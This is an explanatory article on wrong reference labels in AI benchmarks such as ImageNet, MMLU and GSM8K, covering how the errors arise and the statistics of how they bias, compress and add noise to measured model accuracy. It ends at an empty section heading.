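# Label errors in AI benchmarks: how wrong reference answers distort measured model quality

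## What is a label error in a test set, and how does it get there?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with recorded answers that researchers use to measure and compare models. In ImageNet, a computer vision benchmark, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests language models with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and coding benchmarks run tests on programs that a model writes. People or software decided what counts as a correct answer to each problem, and some of those answers are wrong.

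Benchmarking depends on splitting data into a training set and a test set. Developers fit the model on the training set, adjusting it until its outputs come close to the recorded ones. They hold back the test set to estimate how well the model will do on problems it has not seen. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the rules to two: developers may do what they like with the training set, and models are ranked by their performance on the test set. Language models follow this scheme less strictly, since they learn from huge amounts of text from many sources, and many of their benchmarks consist only of a test set.

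An item's reference label is the output that a benchmark counts as correct. The word "label" comes from image classification, where it is the name of a class, but a reference label can also be the answer key to an exam question or the set of tests that a program has to pass. A grader, usually software, compares the model's output with the reference label. The model's measured accuracy is the share of items on which the two match, so it records agreement with the benchmark. Corrected accuracy is the share of items on which the model is right after somebody has checked and repaired the reference labels. Nearly all published scores are measured accuracy.

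In one question from SVAMP, a benchmark of simple arithmetic word problems, Allan brings 5 balloons to the park, Jake brings 6, and Jake then buys 3 more there. The task is to work out how many Jake brought. The correct answer is 6, but SVAMP's reference answer is 9. A model therefore gets no credit for answering correctly, but does get credit for wrongly adding the 3 balloons Jake bought at the park. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists this error among many across fifteen benchmarks.

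A label error is a reference label that is wrong, or that gives one of several right answers as the only one. A benchmark's noise rate is the share of its test items with a label error.

### Kinds of fault

Not every bad item has a wrong key. The items in this table are invented, but each has plenty of real relatives.

| Fault | Item | Reference label | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Earth (D) Mars | A | The answer is B |
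| Several right answers | Which of these numbers is prime? (A) 4 (B) 7 (C) 9 (D) 11 | B | 11 is prime too, so a model that picks D loses a point it earned |
| No right answer | What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Melbourne (C) Perth (D) Brisbane | A | Canberra is not on the list |
| Question too vague | At what age may a person legally buy alcohol? | 21 | True in the United States, false in much of the world, and the question names no country |
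| Faulty grader | What is half of 5? | 2.5 | The model writes "5/2", and a grader that compares characters rejects it |

The planet, prime-number and capital-city items have label errors because their reference answers are wrong or are not the only right ones. The alcohol item's reference answer is correct under an assumption the writer forgot to state, so the fault is in the question, and adding a country would fix it. In the last item, the question and reference answer are both fine, and the fault is in the grader.

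Real items can be harder to classify. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-level problem that asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system. The problem sets the strength of the interaction to 1 but does not say which of two standard ways of writing the interaction it uses, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A model could do the physics perfectly and still not match the reference answer. Experts repaired the item by adding the convention to the question.

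The target and the grader are also harder to tell apart when the reference label is a program. In RuleArena Tax, a model must work out an amount from supplied rules. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's reference program omitted an instruction to enter zero whenever a certain line is negative, so it rejected a $703 answer that followed the instruction. This is an error in the target, though it resembles a grading failure, because the program defines the right answer.

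Some benchmarks also attach a worked explanation to each answer, and the explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the very hard question set Humanity's Last Exam, therefore treats wrong answers, faulty explanations and ambiguity as separate problems that can occur in the same item. A faulty explanation doesn't directly lower a model's score, but it makes the answer key harder to check.

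In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a model to flag possible label errors in 5,440 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing because the official test labels are not public. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged photograph and decided whether it showed the labeled class, an alternative suggested by the model, both or neither. They did not confirm the original label on 2,916 photographs. A majority chose the alternative for 1,428 of these, both classes for 597 and neither for 293, while no option won a majority for the remaining 598. Slightly fewer than half of the 2,916 were therefore mistakes with a clear replacement, and some of the 598 may reflect legitimate disagreement between annotators more than error.

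### Why audits lump the faults together

An audit is a check of a benchmark's reference labels by people, models or both. Many audits report one figure for several kinds of fault, partly because a benchmark score doesn't show whether a point was lost through the model's error, a wrong key or a faulty grader, and partly because anyone repairing a benchmark has to deal with every defect, whatever its type. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a scientific coding benchmark, reports a total of 262 defects, including wrong reference results, numerical tolerances that were too tight, unstated conventions and truncated prompts. Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024) combine unclear questions and wrong keys into one error rate in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. Ansari and colleagues separate model errors from grader errors, but keep a single category for wrong references and ill-posed questions.

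Published error rates are hard to compare because they depend on what the auditor counts. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, together with the grading on a public leaderboard. They found about 30 of the questions invalid. Nearly all were grading faults, such as a grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys accounted for roughly one question each, so an auditor who looked only at the questions and the key would have reported an error rate of about 2%. Many auditors check only those, because finding a grading fault means reading what the models wrote.

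### How the errors get in

The makers of ImageNet took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and typed the class names and their synonyms into image search engines. For "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog". The class they searched for became each picture's proposed label before anyone had looked at the picture. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a description of one class beside a grid of candidate pictures and ticked the pictures that contained an object of that class. A picture with enough ticks went into the dataset.

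Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace many of the faults to that second step. The workers did not choose between labels or know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert who was shown the wrong one and asked whether it was a Norfolk terrier would probably say yes, so the check can miss a search engine's mistake. The instructions also told workers to ignore other objects in the picture. When Tsipras and colleagues had people relabel 10,000 of the images, they found 2,156 with more than one object, and in 650 of those most annotators named a main object other than the one in the label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who have since relabelled the validation set, also blame the search query and the workers' minimal training in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

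Haste makes this worse. The audit by Northcutt and colleagues gives an idea of the pace of such work, since its crowd workers spent about 5 seconds on each image and its expert reviewers spent 67. The two groups found errors at almost the same rate, 42% and 41% of the flagged images they both saw, but the crowd workers were more likely to accept the suggested alternative when neither label fit. For example, they changed the label of one image from "tick" to "scorpion" when the animal was a camel spider, which is neither.

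Errors get into exam questions, by contrast, when people or scripts copy them from textbooks, web pages and scanned papers. Gema and colleagues found chemistry questions in MMLU that ran over several lines in the source, so the end of the question became option A and the real option D was lost. Cutting five options down to four sometimes removed the right one. In other cases the source gave B as the answer and the benchmark recorded C. An item in ThaiExam, a Thai-language benchmark, asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but Truong and colleagues found that no option was correct, apparently because text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking one for three.

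When labelling by hand costs too much, dataset makers use a rule to assign labels. The IMDB set of film reviews, which tests whether a model can tell praise from complaint, counts a review as negative if its writer gave the film 4 out of 10 or lower and as positive if the score was 7 or higher. A warm review with a low score therefore gets the wrong label, even though nobody made a mistake. In 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussion posts, the label is the group in which the writer posted the message, even if the message was off topic. The labels in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents, come from category tags that non-specialists later added to material indexed for lawsuits, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026).

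Rules also produce wrong labels in newer benchmarks that test whether a model can pick the better of two responses. Land and Bikel (2026) found in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the most common source of wrong labels in these benchmarks was the rule used to construct them. Such a rule can mark a response as better because it meets a formal constraint or because an older automatic judge favoured long answers. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the supposedly better response states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

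Wrong labels often spread from one benchmark to another. Human labelling is expensive, so people build new benchmarks out of old ones, and few of them recheck the answers. Land and Bikel found reasoning errors from GSM8K and faulty answer keys from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, unchanged in later benchmarks. Some had been copied across many generated variants of one question. Labels effectively stay fixed after release, while the models scored against them keep improving.

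### Three patterns of noise

Researchers who study wrong labels call them noise, and what the noise does to a score depends heavily on its pattern.

Symmetric noise is equally likely to affect any item and spreads evenly over the wrong answers. For example, each label might have a 5% chance of being replaced by another label chosen at random. Easy items are then mislabeled as often as hard ones, and a tiger is as likely to be labeled "CD player" as "cheetah". Because the errors are random, a model can't learn to predict them and can match a wrong label only by luck. Typing mistakes in an answer key come fairly close to symmetric noise. It is also the easiest pattern to simulate and analyze, which is probably why it appears so often in theory.

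Systematic label noise follows a pattern that a model can learn. Typically, one class is regularly mistaken for another, which the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls asymmetric noise. In ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues note, a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled as a cheetah than as a CD player. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) attributes this kind of error mainly to resemblance between classes. Training and test labels often come from the same process, so a model that learns the confusion in training will repeat it on the test and be scored as correct. In RVL-CDIP, wrong labels were common and tended to be wrong in the same way, and a model trained on them learned the mistaken convention and applied it with high confidence.

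In the remaining pattern, the chance of a wrong label depends on the individual item. If two chest X-rays show the same disease, but one is sharp and typical and the other is blurred and unusual, the blurred one is far more likely to be labeled with the wrong diagnosis. Neither uniformly random errors nor a fixed rate of tiger-for-cheetah swaps captures this, because both treat all members of a class as equally likely to be mislabeled. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes this limit. For benchmarks, the most worrying property of an item is its difficulty. If the questions that models get wrong are also hard for the people who write the answer keys, wrong labels will be concentrated in the items meant to distinguish strong models.

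Real test sets contain all of these. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the errors in their ten datasets were mainly systematic, and the human checks support this. But their search method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class, so it provides little evidence of how much of the noise also depends on the item.

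## How much does a wrong label change a measured score?

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 50 of them have a wrong reference label. A model correctly answers 900 of the 950 items with correct labels. It also correctly answers 40 of the 50 mislabelled items, but gets no points for them. On 4 of the other mislabelled items it gives the same wrong answer as the label and gets a point for each, and on the remaining 6 it gives a different wrong answer. The model scores 904 points, or 90.4%, although it answered 940 items correctly.

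The same bookkeeping works for any test. Call the noise rate e, so that a share 1 − e of the items have correct labels, and let g be the model's accuracy on those. Among the mislabelled items, let r be the share that the model answers truly and s the share on which it repeats the wrong label. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − e)g + es

true accuracy = (1 − e)g + er

True accuracy means the share of all items that the model gets right. Corrected accuracy equals it if the audit finds and repairs every error. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the bias, which is the amount by which the measured score is off:

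bias = e(s − r)

In the example this is 0.05 × (0.08 − 0.80) = −0.036, the missing 3.6 points.

The accuracy on correctly labelled items, g, cancels out, so the bias depends only on the share of labels that are wrong and on how the model answers those items. Since r and s both lie between 0 and 1, the bias is at most e in either direction. If we know only that 5% of the labels are wrong, a score of 93% means the true accuracy is between 88% and 98%. That range is wide when the models being compared differ by only one or two percentage points.

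Label errors usually lower a strong model's score if the model had no chance to learn them, because it answers many of the mislabelled items correctly and is marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* repaired faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, after which eight models scored 30 to 40 points higher on average on the affected items and 7 to 10 points higher on the whole test. If their scores on the remaining items barely moved, about a quarter of the items had been faulty. Some of the gain may have come from clearer questions, though, rather than from correct answers that had been marked wrong.

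The bias is positive when a model repeats wrong labels more often than it gets the true answer. Northcutt and colleagues studied the mislabeled ImageNet photographs that had a clear correct label. Larger models tended to match the original label more often than smaller models did, and the corrected label less often, so they had a higher s and a lower r. Label errors therefore raised the larger models' scores relative to those of the smaller ones, which can change which model ranks first.

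The effect also depends on the kind of label error. If an item has two right answers and the label records only one, a model that matches the label is right, but a model that gives the other answer is marked wrong. Such items can therefore lower a measured score but not raise it. If an item has no right answer, it has no true score, and the usual solution is to drop it. Northcutt and colleagues dropped the images for which their reviewers found no clear label.

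### Random errors

Under symmetric noise nobody has to measure r and s, because both follow from the model's true accuracy, a. Wrong labels are equally likely on all items, so the model is as good on the mislabelled items as on the others, and g and r both equal a. To repeat a wrong label, the model must first be wrong, which has probability 1 − a. It must also pick the same wrong answer as the label. With K possible answers there are K − 1 wrong ones, and the label is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of a match is 1/(K − 1). That makes s equal to (1 − a)/(K − 1), and

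measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(K − 1)

The first term is the credit for correct answers to correctly labelled questions, and the second is the credit for wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. Here are the results for a test with four options per question and 5% wrong labels.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | True errors per 1,000 items | Apparent errors per 1,000 items | Growth in errors |
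|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.0% | 300 | 330 | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 85.7% | 100 | 143 | 1.4 times |
| 96% | 91.3% | 40 | 87 | 2.2 times |
| 98% | 93.1% | 20 | 69 | 3.4 times |
| 100% | 95.0% | 0 | 50 | – |

The 70% model loses 3 points and the 98% model loses almost 5, because the stronger model has more correct answers that wrong labels can mark as incorrect. The weaker model's apparent error rate rises by a tenth, while the stronger model's more than triples. Anyone who reads through the 98% model's apparent mistakes to find out what it can't do will mostly be reading label errors.

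Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, pointed out that labels from user feedback or outside adjudicators have higher error rates than the best spam filters. Suppose a filter is wrong on 0.5% of messages and the labels are wrong on 6%. Each message is either spam or not, so a filter that misclassifies a mislabelled message agrees with the label and is scored as correct. The measured error rate is 5.5% if all of the filter's mistakes fall on mislabelled messages and 6.5% if none do. A filter with twice as many mistakes could easily score just as well.

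### The ceiling

If a fraction e of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e, because it loses a point on every mislabelled item. With 5% wrong labels, it scores 95%.

The ceiling also holds for some systematic noise. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that 1 − e is the highest expected score, and that a perfect classifier reaches it, if the chance of each wrong label depends only on the item's true class and the right label remains the most common one in every class. For example, if 10% of tigers are labelled "cheetah" and nothing in the photographs shows which ones, the best policy is to answer "tiger" every time and be marked wrong on that 10%. But if the mislabelled tigers were all in tall grass, a model could learn to call tigers in tall grass cheetahs and score above the ceiling by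 repeating the label errors. A model could also exceed the ceiling through contamination, meaning that its training data contained the answer key. A score well above 1 − e is therefore a warning sign of one of these problems, provided the estimate of e is good.

Chen and colleagues also bound the true error of a model that comes close to the ceiling. It is at most the model's distance from the ceiling divided by the smallest margin in any class. A class's margin is the share of its items with the right label minus the share with the most common wrong label. If the class with the smallest margin has the right label on 70% of items and the most common wrong label on 25%, the margin is 0.45, and a model one point below the ceiling could have a true error rate of up to about 2.2%.

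The ceiling is only as reliable as the estimate of e. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker in a Tamil telephone call has finished their turn, puts its label accuracy at 97.1%. This figure combines 99.3% for clips on which two sources of evidence agreed and 93.5% for the disputed ones. The estimate comes from one person listening to 197 clips, and three of that person's own labels turned out to be wrong. The best model scored 86.13%, and *TamilEOT* concludes that label quality isn't what limits the model.

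Label errors also lower scores that are far below the ceiling. If the benchmark's label errors were random and each clip had two possible answers, a measured accuracy of 86.1% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 88.4%.

### Smaller gaps between models

Collecting the terms with a in the symmetric formula gives a straight line:

measured accuracy = e/(K − 1) + a(1 − eK/(K − 1))

The gap between any two models therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − eK/(K − 1), which is 0.933 for four options and 5% noise. A gap of 28 points becomes 26.1, and a gap of 2 points becomes 1.87. A model that guesses at random keeps its score of 1/K, and the noise moves every other score toward that value. The order of the models stays the same as long as the factor is positive, which for four options means any noise rate below 75%.

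With two options, the factor is 1 − 2e. Dorner and Hardt (2024) reach the same result in *Don't Label Twice*. They compare two binary classifiers whose true accuracies differ by ε, using labels that are correct with probability q, and find an expected measured gap of (2q − 1)ε. They also show that the better classifier keeps its expected lead even if the label errors aren't random, as long as the labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right.

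### How many more items a comparison needs

Wrong labels do more harm by making a strong model's score more variable than by shrinking its lead by 7%. A score on n items varies from one draw of items to another, with variance p(1 − p)/n for a model with measured accuracy p. This variance is largest when p is 50% and small when p is near 100%. Wrong labels move a strong model's measured accuracy away from 100%, which increases the variance.

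With 5% wrong labels on four-option questions, it takes about 2.8 times as many items to tell apart two models with true accuracies of 98% and 96%, if each is tested on its own random set of items. The number of items needed is proportional to the sum of the two p(1 − p) terms, where p is a model's measured accuracy, divided by the square of the gap between the two accuracies. The wrong labels raise the sum from 0.058 to 0.144, which multiplies the number of items by about 2.5. They also shrink the gap from 2 points to 1.87, which multiplies it by another 1.15.

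Most benchmarks run every model on the same items, which allows a paired comparison of two models. Only items where exactly one model matches the label affect the difference between their scores. When both models give the true answer to a mislabelled item, both lose the point and the difference stays the same. Two strong models will both do this on most mislabelled items, so most of the extra variance from label errors disappears.

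The table shows roughly how many items a benchmark needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two models at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Clean labels | 5% wrong labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model (number per model) | 1,140 | 3,240 | 2.8 times |
| Same items, unrelated mistakes | 1,140 | 1,260 | 1.1 times |
| Same items, weaker model also misses everything the stronger one misses | 380 | 430 | 1.1 times |

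Real models tend to fail on the same hard items, so most real pairs fall somewhere between the last two rows. The calculation needs each model's result on each item, which leaderboards that publish only totals don't provide. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) cites an industry analysis of MMLU, GSM8K and the coding benchmark HumanEval, which found that many published gaps between models were within the benchmark's noise. That analysis counted only the variation from choosing items and generating answers, and label errors add to it.

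More items reduce the chance variation but not the bias. On a test of a million items with 5% wrong labels, a model that answers every item correctly still scores only 95%. Benchmark makers often collect several labels per item and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for finding the better of two binary classifiers with a large enough labelling budget, it is better to collect one label each for more items, and the difference between chance variation and bias explains why.

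Their rough argument compares collecting three labels per item with spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items. Tripling the items improves the ratio of signal to noise by √3, about 1.73, whereas a majority vote of three raises the expected gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that a label is correct. That factor is never more than 1.5. The result can fail if the label noise favours the worse classifier or if unlabelled items are expensive. It also applies only to choosing between models, and voting still matters for measuring how good one model is. If each label is correct 95% of the time and the annotators' mistakes are independent, a majority of three is correct 99.3% of the time, so voting raises a perfect model's expected score by more than 4 points.

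Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, asked how many noisily labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item for estimating a single classifier's error rate. They assumed a known mislabelling rate and a classifier whose mistakes are independent of the labeller's, and they found the number "surprisingly low" for realistic error rates. It is low for a weak classifier but higher for an accurate one. With 5% wrong labels, the two-class formula gives about 1.3 noisy items per clean one at 70% accuracy and about 4 at 98%.

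### Working back to the true score

If the noise is symmetric and e is known, solving the formula for a recovers the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − e/(K − 1)) / (1 − eK/(K − 1))

If a model scores 93.13% on four-option questions and 5% of the labels are wrong, its estimated true accuracy is (0.9313 − 0.0167)/0.9333, or 98%. This calculation doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses it to check whether a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy when the labels are noisy. The paper groups predictions by confidence and estimates each group's true accuracy using only its noisy accuracy and average noise rate.

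Epidemiologists have used an equivalent formula for decades. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. It depends on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a real case, and its specificity, the probability that it clears a healthy person:

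true prevalence = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In a benchmark, "the model's answer is right" corresponds to having the disease, and "the answer matches the label" corresponds to a positive test. The sensitivity is 1 − e, because a right answer gets credit unless the label is wrong. The specificity is 1 − e/(K − 1), because a wrong answer gets credit with probability e/(K − 1). Putting these into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the formula for a above.

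Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates more than halves the estimated prevalence, to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the estimate is compatible with no infections at all. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

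Researchers have since adapted the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers, for example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is small. The correction also fails when an automatic judge reports no defects in a batch that contains some, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a batch, made up of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

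#### Getting the noise rate wrong

The inversion gives a model's true accuracy only if the noise rate e is right. The next table applies it with different guesses for e to the two models on the four-option test, which have true accuracies of 98% and 70% and measured scores of 93.1% and 67.0%.

| Assumed noise rate | Estimate for the 98% model | Estimate for the 70% model |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96.0% | 68.8% |
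| 4% | 97.0% | 69.4% |
| 5% (correct) | 98.0% | 70.0% |
| 6% | 99.1% | 70.7% |
| 7% | 100.1% | 71.3% |

For the strong model, an error of one percentage point in e shifts the estimate by about a point. Guessing 4% instead of 5% raises the model's estimated error rate by half, from 2% to 3%. An audit's figure for e can shift by far more than a point depending on which faults the auditor counts, as with GSM8K.

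An impossible result such as 100.1% is still informative. Edwards and colleagues point out that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity can be ruled out because they could not have produced the observed share of positives at any true prevalence. Similarly, if a model scores 93.1%, random label errors can't affect more than about 6.9% of the items, apart from chance variation. If a credible audit finds errors in 10% of the labels, that is evidence that the model is repeating some of the wrong labels.

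#### When the errors follow a pattern

Systematic noise causes a more serious failure, because the corrected score can look reasonable. Suppose again that a four-option test has 1,000 items and 50 wrong labels. A model gets 900 of the 950 correctly labelled items right. It has learned some of the answer key's mistakes, so it repeats the wrong label on 25 of the 50 mislabelled items and gives the true answer on 20. Its measured accuracy is 92.5% and its true accuracy is 92.0%, so the raw score is nearly right. The symmetric formula changes the score to 97.3%, even with the correct value of e.

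The formula assumes that the model almost never repeats a wrong label, but here it does so half the time. In medical terms, the test's sensitivity and specificity differ between models. Edwards and colleagues handle the same problem in epidemiology by estimating the two rates separately for each group of patients. A benchmark would need separate estimates for each model, which requires finding mislabelled items and working out their true answers.

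The formula is also inaccurate when label errors fall on hard items, even if no model has learned those errors. For example, a model with 98% true accuracy might answer only half of the mislabelled items correctly because they are unusually difficult. If 5% of all labels are wrong and the model repeats the wrong label on a tenth of those items, its measured score falls by 2 points, compared with almost 5 under symmetric noise. The formula would then overestimate the model's true accuracy.

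Newer methods weaken some of these assumptions. Lam and Stork had already derived upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its mistakes are related to the labeller's. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) treats the true score as an unknown quantity and calculates a probability distribution for it. Su compares this to grading a quiz with answer keys from teaching assistants with poor handwriting. The students' answers are also evidence about the right answers, so the best estimate of the grade uses both the keys and the students' answers.

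The method produces ranges for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and can handle several labellers whose mistakes are related, but it needs a good model of how labels go wrong, including how often each class is mistaken for another. Su's review of earlier work describes a 2018 comparison by Holodnak and colleagues, in which methods that assumed independent labellers became less reliable as the labellers' mistakes became more alike.

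### Rare classes

Accuracy counts every item equally, so it is a poor measure when the class of interest is rare. In that case, researchers usually report recall, the share of real cases the model finds, and precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are real cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Wrong labels distort all three scores far more than they distort accuracy, because mislabelled members of the common class can outnumber the whole rare class.

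*Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) simulates label errors for satellite images, using a classifier that is right on 85% of the cases in each of two classes. In one scenario, the reference labels are right on 86% of the cases, and their errors are independent of the classifier's. If 100 of 10,000 places belong to the rare class, the reference labels mark 86 of them correctly but also wrongly mark 1,386 of the other 9,900. The rare class then appears to cover 14.7% of the places instead of 1%.

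The classifier flags only 281 of the 1,472 places with a positive label, so its recall appears to be 19% when it is really 85%. As the class gets even rarer, the apparent recall falls toward 15%. Here, precision and F1 appear too high because false alarms that coincide with label errors count as correct. True precision is about 5% but appears to be 18%, and true F1 is about 10% but also appears to be 18%.

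Recall is also overstated if the classifier and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes. In the scenarios of *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, a 10% error in the reference labels caused recall to be underestimated by 18.5% when the errors were independent and overestimated by 12.3% when they were correlated. One of recall's main advantages is that it doesn't depend on how common the class is, but Foody (2023) shows in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that it does when the labels are imperfect. The same model can therefore get very different recall on two benchmarks with equally careful labellers because the class is rarer in one of them.

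## How do errors in test labels differ from errors in training labels?

A model can learn the right answers from training data that is often wrong, as long as there is plenty of data and the errors don't consistently favor the same wrong answers. But when a test label is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, however many other items the test contains.

When a model trains on many similar examples, correct labels on some can make up for wrong labels on others. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has eight possible inputs, four in each of two classes. Each training label has a 25% chance of being wrong. With four training examples, a classifier that fits them all has seen at most half of the inputs and can only guess at the rest. With eight, it has seen each input once in their illustration, so it copies the labels, errors included, and is right 75%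 of the time. With 32, the same inputs appear repeatedly with conflicting labels, and the best fit gives each input its most common label, which is correct for all eight. The classifier's accuracy on the training data falls to 75% because it no longer reproduces the errors.

Repetition in the training data helps a learner overcome label errors. At a 25% error rate, the most common label for an input is wrong 25% of the time if the input appears once, 10% if it appears five times, 3.4% if it appears 11 times and 0.6% if it appears 21 times. Real photographs hardly ever repeat, so a learner has to treat similar ones as copies. This works only if the true class is the most frequent label for each kind of input. If most inputs of a certain kind carry the same wrong label, more data only makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

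### What deep networks can tolerate

Early experiments suggested that deep networks could learn well despite many wrong training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added increasing numbers of randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. Since a random label is right a tenth of the time, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Networks reached 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the true class was among a network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

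Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong classes. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy on MNIST stayed close to what it was with random noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

However, the method never reduced the number of correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. A dataset maker with a fixed number of examples is worse off, because every wrong label replaces a correct one.

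Later theory explained this robustness and its limits. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with symmetric noise over K classes, certain networks approach the best possible classifier as data grow, provided the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K. With ten classes the limit is 90%, just above the rate in the noisiest MNIST experiment, where 90 of every 101 labels (about 89%) were wrong.

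*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) covers the harder case in which the chance of an error depends on the individual input. It uses "relative signal strength" to measure how much of the evidence for the right class remains in the noisy labels. Suppose an input certainly belongs to class 2, but 30% of labels for such inputs are class 1, 60% are class 2 and 10% are class 3. Class 2 leads the next most common class by 0.3, compared with 1 for clean labels, so the relative signal strength is 0.3. If a wrong class has the most labels, the strength is zero.

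Their lower bound on the extra error, for the hardest problems of a given type, has two parts. One is roughly

1/(κ√n)

where n is the number of training examples and κ is the signal strength on most inputs. It shrinks as data grow, though a strength of 0.3 means that a learner needs about 11 times as many examples for the same guarantee. The other part is (K − 1)/K times the share of inputs whose strength is no better than κ, and no amount of noisy data removes it. Zhu and colleagues show that training as if the labels were clean comes close to this bound. Without extra information about the noise, then, no clever algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

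These results come from large datasets, but fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an already trained model to a task, often uses small ones. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 2,818 examples to read a message and pick from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Randomly changing 10% of the labels had no detectable effect on accuracy, while changing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points and changing 40% lowered it by 8.7. When they instead replaced 20% of the labels with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. They ran each noise setting only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

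High rates of training label errors can do a lot of damage even when most labels are still correct. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports on three language models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. Flipping 20% of the training labels lowered their scores by 0.6 to 3.7 points. With 40% flipped, Qwen2 fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, GPT-2 from 91.3% to 75.5% and Llama-2 from 94.1% to 85.1%. Typing errors in the reviews made almost no difference.

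### More test items, same bias

Adding test items reduces only the chance variation in a score, not the error caused by wrong labels. The table shows the 95% interval around the expected score of 93.1% for a model that answers 98% of four-option questions correctly, on a test with 5% random label errors.

| Test items | 95% interval for the score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 88.2% to 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 91.6% to 94.7% |
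| 10,000 | 92.6% to 93.6% |
| 100,000 | 93.0% to 93.3% |

Only the smallest test's interval contains the true accuracy, and only because that interval is so wide. As the tests get larger, the intervals narrow around a figure that is almost five points too low.

Research on noisy training labels depends on good test labels. Rolnick and colleagues tested their networks on clean labels, and Khan and Misri left their test labels unchanged in every run. Northcutt and colleagues note that researchers either add artificial errors to clean data, which may not resemble real errors, or train on naturally noisy data and often have to measure the result with noisy labels too. So a finding that a network tolerates 20% noise applies to errors in its training labels, not its test labels.

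### Choosing models with a noisy validation set

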